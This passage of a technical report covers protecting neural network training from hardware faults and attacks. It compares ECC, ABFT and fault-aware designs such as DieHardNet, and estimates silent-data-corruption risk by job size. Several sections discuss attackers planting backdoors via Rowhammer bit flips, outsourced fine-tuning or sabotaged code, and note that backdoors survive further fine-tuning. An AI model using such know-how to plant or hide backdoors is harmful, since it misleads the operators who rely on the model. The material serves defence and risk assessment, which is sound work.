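| ABFT | yes, but it misses weights that were already wrong |
| Avoiding weak memory pages | yes, but training needs more memory |
| Weight hashes with reload | only for weights that the run doesn't change |
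| Stored reference output | no, because the correct output changes as the model learns |
| Activation bounds measured on the finished model | no, because normal activations change too |

ABFT is stronger during inference because the operator can calculate the sums of the weights in advance. In the earlier example, the second row of B was 7 and 8, with a sum of 15. Suppose B holds the weights and a flip turns the 8 into 10. Using the stored sum of 15, the program calculates that the second row of the product should add up to 93. The row adds up to 101 instead, so the program detects the error. In training, the program has to recalculate the sum after every update. If the flip happens before that calculation, the new sum is 17, the expected total is also 101, and the program misses the error.

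ECC works the same way in training and inference, but the crashes and hangs it causes matter less in training. In *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) exposed a GPU to a neutron beam while it ran an image classifier. Turning ECC on reduced the rate of harmless wrong outputs by more than half but roughly tripled the rate of crashes and hangs, mostly because ECC stops the program when it detects two flipped bits. A training run can restart from a checkpoint after a crash, whereas a system that controls a vehicle may need an answer immediately.

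Avoiding weak memory pages, which contain cells that Rowhammer can flip, would protect training as well as inference. In the *ROBBIN* tests, this reduced the attack's success to what the trigger achieved alone. But 7.1% to 60.9% of the pages on the three modules were weak. AdamW in 32-bit numbers needs 12 bytes per weight for the master copy and the two running averages, while inference in a 16-bit format needs two. Training would therefore need at least six times as much safe memory for the same model.

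Activation bounds are useful during inference because a trained network behaves fairly consistently. A second detector by Köylü and colleagues measures the share of active neurons in each layer on clean data, then flags a layer whose share is too far from the average, for example by more than three standard deviations. Bounds measured early in a training run would soon be out of date. The training checks described earlier avoid this problem by comparing values with those from recent steps or other workers.

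A limit built into the network's design, such as ReLU6, works during training because the network learns with it from the start. Hong and colleagues found that ReLU6 reduced the share of vulnerable weights in AlexNet from 47% to 3%. ReLU6 limits only activations, though, so a fault can still produce a huge gradient.

Storing weights in fewer bits also helps protect a finished model, since a flip in an 8-bit integer can change the weight by no more than half the format's range. In Hong and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, low-precision weights reduced the vulnerable share from 50% to 1% or 2%. Training needs finer steps than 8 bits allow. If 256 values cover the range from −1 to 1, they are about 0.008 apart, and an update of 0.00002 would normally round to zero. This is one reason training uses the more precise master copy described earlier, where a flip can still change a weight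 by a large amount.

### Two meanings of "fault-tolerant training"

"Protecting training" can mean ensuring that a training run produces a good model even if faults occur during the run, or that the trained model tolerates faults later, during inference. Neither guarantees the other. A run that detects and repairs every fault ends with the same weights as a run on perfect hardware, and those weights may be as fragile as those Hong and colleagues tested. A run meant to produce a robust model can still fail because of a defective GPU.

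DieHardNet, the network that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested in the neutron beam, is an example of training a network to tolerate faults during inference. They started with ResNet-44, a standard image classifier, replaced its ReLU activations with ReLU6, moved the activations before normalisation and added a filter for NaNs. During training, they also corrupted blocks of values in one layer's output for 75% of the images, so that the network would learn to classify images correctly despite such errors. This increased training time by up to 30% but did not increase inference time. Without faults, DieHardNet classified 91.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.2% for the original network.

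| Test | Original network | DieHardNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to simulated errors in layer outputs, CIFAR-10 | 18.2 points | 5.9 points |
| Simulated instruction faults that changed the answer, CIFAR-10 | 10.65% | 0.10% |
| Simulated instruction faults that changed the answer, CIFAR-100 | 10.53% | 1.80% |
| Wrong answers in the neutron beam, older GPU (DieHardNet = 1) | 3.53 | 1 |
| Wrong answers in the neutron beam, newer GPU with ECC off (DieHardNet = 1) | 1.19 | 1 |
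| Wrong answers in the neutron beam, newer GPU with ECC on (DieHardNet = 1) | 2.7 | 1 |

The paper's headline claim of up to 100 times fewer critical errors comes from the simulation in the second row. Under real radiation, the improvement was 1.2 to 3.5 times. Most of the benefit seems to come from the network's design. In the first test, ReLU6 alone reduced the loss of accuracy from 18.2 to 10.6 points, and adding the deliberate errors reduced it only to 9.35. The deliberate errors helped more when ReLU6 came before normalisation, lowering the loss from 7.73 to 5.92 points.

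The experiments also give indirect evidence about faults during training. The network could learn when 75% of the images had errors, but not when all of them did. Training with single wrong values didn't make the model more robust, apparently because they hardly affected its weights. This fits the earlier finding that most small faults fade. The researchers also suspect that larger errors distorted the averages that batch normalisation stores. Yi He found that this was one way a brief fault could do lasting harm.

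*FAT-RABBIT* (Pourmehrani, Bahrami and colleagues, 2024) is designed to protect against attackers rather than radiation. It trains a network so that few of its weights have a large influence on the output, which leaves an attacker fewer useful bits to flip. It also uses a modified optimiser, M-SAM, to help the model cope with flips that change a weight by a large amount. The method needs no extra hardware during inference, but it doesn't check whether the training computation was correct.

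For protecting the learning phase, Breier and colleagues cite *Activation Function Manipulation for Fault Tolerant Feedforward Neural Networks* (Taniguchi, Kamiura and colleagues, 1999). This paper probably belongs with DieHardNet and FAT-RABBIT, since its title describes a fault-tolerant network, not a fault-tolerant training process. The same four researchers later described a method of that kind in more detail in *A Learning Algorithm with Activation Function Manipulation for Fault Tolerant Neural Networks* (Kamiura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2001). They consider connections between neurons that become stuck at a fixed value. To help the network tolerate them, they use a gentler activation curve in the output layer and make the curve in the hidden layer steeper once training has converged.

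A steeper curve helps because it pushes a neuron's output close to 0 or 1, where a moderate error makes little difference. Suppose a fault lowers a neuron's sum from 2 to 1. The output drops from 0.88 to 0.73 with the ordinary sigmoid curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), but only from nearly 1 to 0.993 with a curve five times as steep. Another paper from the group, *An improvement in weight-fault tolerance of feedforward neural networks*, also proposes networks that tolerate stuck weights. If the 1999 paper follows the same approach, it doesn't support the suggestion in *SNIFF* that such methods could protect learning in an unprotected environment.

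## When is a model trained without protection at risk?

Accidents and attacks need separate risk estimates. The risk of an accident grows with the amount of computing, so errors are unlikely in a small job but should be expected in a very large one. An attacker may need only one opportunity, which a one-hour job can provide as well as a three-month one.

### Estimating the risk of an accident

The expected number of events is a job's GPU hours divided by the GPU hours per event. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on that run, confirms the six suspected SDC interruptions behind the earlier figure of one event per 3.5 million GPU hours. A one-day job on eight GPUs uses 192 GPU hours, so its expected number of events is 192 / 3,500,000 ≈ 0.000055, or about one event per 18,000 such jobs.

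Newer data from Meta suggest a higher rate. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 678 unexpected interruptions of training on about 32,000 GPUs and attribute 37 of them to numerical errors or SDC. They don't say how long the training took, but they give an average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, the training took about 57 million GPU hours, with one such interruption per 1.5 million. The category is broader than in the Llama 3 paper because it includes NaN errors, but Meta traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, which suggests that faulty hardware caused them.

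The same paper estimates that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, almost three times as many failures per GPU hour as the first figure implies. If SDC's share of failures stayed the same, SDC would occur once per 0.55 million GPU hours.

These counts cover only errors that interrupted training. At ByteDance, five out of six incidents never showed up as failures, so the true rate could be six times higher. A test by Zheng and colleagues suggests a factor of four, since alarms on the loss and the gradient's length caught only 25% of their confirmed defective GPUs. Six is probably too much for Meta's newer figure, because Meta found some of those errors by evaluating the model. The table therefore treats it as an upper estimate:

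| Job | GPU hours | Events at the Llama 3 rate | Events at the 2026 rate | Six times the 2026 rate | Chance of at least one defective GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs, 1 day | 192 | 0.000055 | 0.00013 | 0.00075 | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| 64 GPUs, 1 week | 10,752 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 1% to 6% |
| 1,000 GPUs, 30 days | 720,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 20% to 63% |
| 16,000 GPUs, 54 days | 20.7 million | 6 | 14 | 81 | 97% or more |

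The expected count reaches one between 0.25 million and 3.5 million GPU hours, depending on the rate. For comparison, training GPT-3 took nearly 300 GPU-years, or about 2.6 million GPU hours, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), though on an older type of GPU.

### The chance of getting a bad machine

The last column matters most for small jobs, because errors cluster on a few machines. Seven of Meta's servers caused more than five interruptions each. If each of the seven had one defective GPU, about one GPU in 4,600 was defective, which gives the lower figures in the column.

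The higher figures assume one in 1,000. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives this as Google's estimate for all types of computing chip, with a range of 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 platforms. Meta (2025) also gives one in 1,000, so the figure that ZenML passed on comes from the company. Google's estimate covers a chip's time in service, while Meta's seven servers failed during what was probably about 74 days of training. That difference alone could explain why Google's share is higher.

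Mitra and colleagues also added checks to thousands of real training jobs on machine-learning chips they knew were defective, to measure how often the chips made errors. The median chip produced one wrong output every 1,100 hours of checking (916,000 per billion hours). A one-day job that included such a chip would have about a 2% chance of an error. Since the chance of getting a defective chip is 0.8%, about one in 5,700 one-day jobs would have an error, which is within the range in the table.

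But the median is a poor guide to the worst chips. If one defective chip in ten made errors constantly, about one job in 1,250 would have a great many errors. The risk also isn't independent across jobs. A single bad server could damage all 100 small models that a team trains on it.

The experiments on real defective machines showed that an error doesn't usually ruin a model. Ordinary tests tend to reveal severe damage. For a job on a few GPUs, it is reasonable to train without special checks, test the model on held-out data, and repeat the training on another machine if the result looks odd.

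Training without protection is not reasonable for a run on thousands of GPUs that lasts weeks. In one case at Meta, 32 consecutive weights in a model with two trillion weights suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Salpekar and colleagues say that investigating such errors took several hours to several days, even with Meta's tools.

All of these rates come from companies that look for bad hardware and remove it, so they may be too low for a smaller provider. On one of Google's server platforms, testing machines for a few days after installation found only 12% of the defective ones that Google eventually identified. A provider that tests its machines only once will keep most of the defective ones in service.

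### Judging the risk of an attack

The risk of an attack is better judged by who has access to the training than by a rate of attacks per GPU hour. Nobody has such a rate, and it would be of little use because attackers choose their targets. Someone who can write to the checkpoint storage can replace the whole model without access to a GPU. Someone who maintains a shared software library can change the loss code in every job that uses it. Khalid and colleagues add that even if the cloud provider is honest, another customer might intercept the traffic and interfere with the training.

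The risk also depends on what an attacker would gain. Suppose an outside firm trains two models. One approves loans, and anyone can apply, so an attacker could profit from a backdoor just by filling in an application. The other predicts a factory's electricity use from the factory's own meters. An outsider would gain little from a backdoor there and would have trouble getting a trigger into the data. The firm has the same access in both cases, but only the loan model justifies an expensive defence.

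A resentful employee may want only to ruin the training run. Such an attacker does not care how the model would later be used, but this kind of sabotage is much easier to notice than a backdoor.

Finally, how serious a rare failure is depends on its consequences. A triggered backdoor in a film recommender shows someone the wrong film, but if a model can approve payments or control a vehicle, even one triggered failure may be unacceptable, however good the model's average accuracy is.

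### Seven settings compared

| Setting | Leading risk | Evidence | Cheapest useful protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated cluster of one's own | a defective GPU | strong: production data from several operators | the same test job on every server, repeated regularly |
| Rented GPUs, not shared | a defective GPU, or a malicious package in the customer's own software | strong for defects; known packages stole data or computing time | the same test job, and pinned packages |
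| GPU shared with strangers | Rowhammer | moderate: real attacks on four workstation cards, but none on a training run | renting a whole GPU |
| Fine-tuning by an outside firm | a planted backdoor | moderate: reliable in experiments, but no proven public case | repeating the firm's work in-house |
| Volunteers' machines | false or faulty gradients | moderate: proofs and experiments | repeating random pieces of work on trusted machines |
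| Devices that learn in the field | tampering by whoever holds the device | weak: simulations, and laser tests on a chip that wasn't training | a fixed test before accepting each update, and a clean copy to restore |
| Computing in orbit | radiation | weak: a prediction, and beam tests of finished models on the ground | ECC, and repeating suspicious steps |

Meta uses the test job in the first two rows. Each server trains the same model on the same data, with settings that make every operation give the same result each time. After a fixed number of steps, all the servers should have identical checkpoints, so a server whose checkpoint differs is suspect. The test adds little overhead because it runs before or between real jobs. It will miss a GPU that makes errors very rarely, but that GPU is also less likely to harm a small job.

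A customer who rents only two servers can tell when their results differ, but not which server is wrong. Comparing them with a third server of the same type, or with a saved result from an earlier test, would show which one is faulty. The customer can then ask the provider for a different machine, which is one advantage of renting over owning.

Isolation protects a private cluster from other tenants, but not from the packages installed on it or from its own staff. An intern carried out the sabotage at ByteDance. An owner who has dealt with defective GPUs should therefore look next at who can change shared code and checkpoints.

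On a shared GPU, an attack is more likely to interrupt training than to backdoor the model. Lin and colleagues estimate that their Rowhammer attack would cause an uncorrectable memory error about every 20 minutes on an RTX A5000 with ECC on. Recovery in the cloud can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker sharing the card might keep it out of service about half the time. Anyone who has to share a GPU should ask whether ECC is on, since not every provider lets customers enable it. Ordinary users can read the card's count of corrected errors, so customers don't have to rely on the provider to notice an attack.

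A customer who hires an outside firm to fine-tune a model can buy the method instead of the model. The firm hands over its data, code and settings, and the customer reviews them and runs the fine-tuning on trusted machines with a random seed the customer chooses. This is realistic because fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than the original training. If the firm refuses to reveal its data, this approach does not work, and the customer should treat the model as untrusted.

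Volunteer projects can combine gradients with a robust rule such as MultiKrum, but these rules assume that most workers are honest, and one person may register many machines under different names. Projects can also repeat random pieces of work on trusted machines and compare the results. This check doesn't depend on an honest majority, and it also catches faulty hardware, which is useful because nobody has screened the volunteers' machines. How reliable the comparison is depends on how well the project controls rounding differences between the volunteers' GPUs.

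Someone who holds a device in the field can probably do more damage by showing it misleading examples than by aiming a laser at its chip. The damage stays on that device unless the manufacturer merges what its devices have learned into a shared model, which puts the manufacturer in much the same position as a volunteer project.

Radiation is a minor cause of errors on the ground, but Altenbernd and colleagues note that it may matter more if companies build data centres in space, as some have proposed. Their method of repeating a step after an alarm would probably work better in orbit than on Earth, because a particle strike, unlike a worn circuit, doesn't affect the second attempt. Radiation can also permanently damage chips, which would be difficult to replace in orbit, so an operator would also need spare GPUs.

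### What to do with a model that is already trained

For a small model, the simplest option is to train it again somewhere trustworthy. Another day on eight GPUs will usually cost less than having engineers investigate the first run. If the old and new models do about equally well on the same tests, the old one is unlikely to have serious accidental damage, but it could still contain a backdoor.

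When retraining is too expensive and the concern is accidental damage, the operator can start by checking the logs for NaNs, skipped steps, loss spikes and restarts without a known cause. Comparing successive checkpoints can also reveal weights that suddenly jumped, like the 32 at Meta. If the operator recorded which server held which weights, they can trace the jump to a machine, which is how Meta found the faulty one. Most errors are less obvious than this, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model is undamaged.

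The next step is to test the hardware, if it is still available. The best test is the original training job, because general stress tests miss too many defective GPUs. GPU-Burn, a common stress program, caught 20% of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues had confirmed. PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors, caught 37.5%. Detailed monitoring can hide a fault. When Zheng and colleagues recorded intermediate results, the error rate fell on two defective GPUs, probably because the recording changed the timing.

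Sending a suspect chip back to its manufacturer may not show whether it is faulty either. Manufacturers couldn't reproduce any fault in 36% of the chips that Google returned for analysis. Some of those chips may have been sound, but Mitra and colleagues say that manufacturers also have trouble recreating the conditions in which a chip failed. A customer who rented the machines can ask whether the provider has since withdrawn any of them.

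Replaying part of the training from a checkpoint is more informative, but only if the original run was deterministic, and many unprotected runs were not. Zheng and colleagues found that changing the layout of the network between the GPUs changed the loss, and that using 64 GPUs instead of 128 changed it by more than a faulty GPU did. A replay on a smaller cluster therefore can't confirm a small error. It can still help diagnose a large one, because a loss spike that appears only on certain machines suggests a hardware fault.

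If the concern is an attack, the investigation should cover people and software instead of GPUs:

- Who could change the code, the data or the checkpoints, and did anyone do so without a reason?
- Do the installed packages match versions known to be malicious?
- Do the final weights match the last checkpoint that the training job signed?

The answers are unreliable if they come from logs the suspected person could edit. In that case, retraining has to start from a trusted model, with reviewed code and on other machines. Fine-tuning the suspect model further is not a substitute, because backdoors survived it in several of the experiments described earlier.

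An owner who can't retrain a model can still limit what it can do. The owner could give it inputs only from trusted people, or require a person's approval before it spends money or changes a system. A second model could check the first model's answers, but it should come from a different supplier and be built from a different starting model, or it may have the same backdoor.

### What official guidance asks for

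US guidance so far concentrates on data and access. *AI Data Security* (2025), published jointly by the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in other countries, covers the data used to train and run AI systems. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, so it is advisory, not binding.

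*NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, lists three main risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. The agencies recommend controls for four phases of an AI system's life. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists ten steps, starting with verifying the sources of the data. Such measures help against poisoned or altered data, but an organisation could address all three risks and still train on a defective GPU or with a changed loss function.

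NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems, including parts such as training data and model weights. The catalogue already includes controls on access rights, audit logs and software changes, which are the usual defences against sabotaged training code. NIST first called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems and has since replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the name.

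The part most relevant to small organisations covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI. In January 2026 it was still an annotated outline, in which NIST (2026) asked readers which controls to add.
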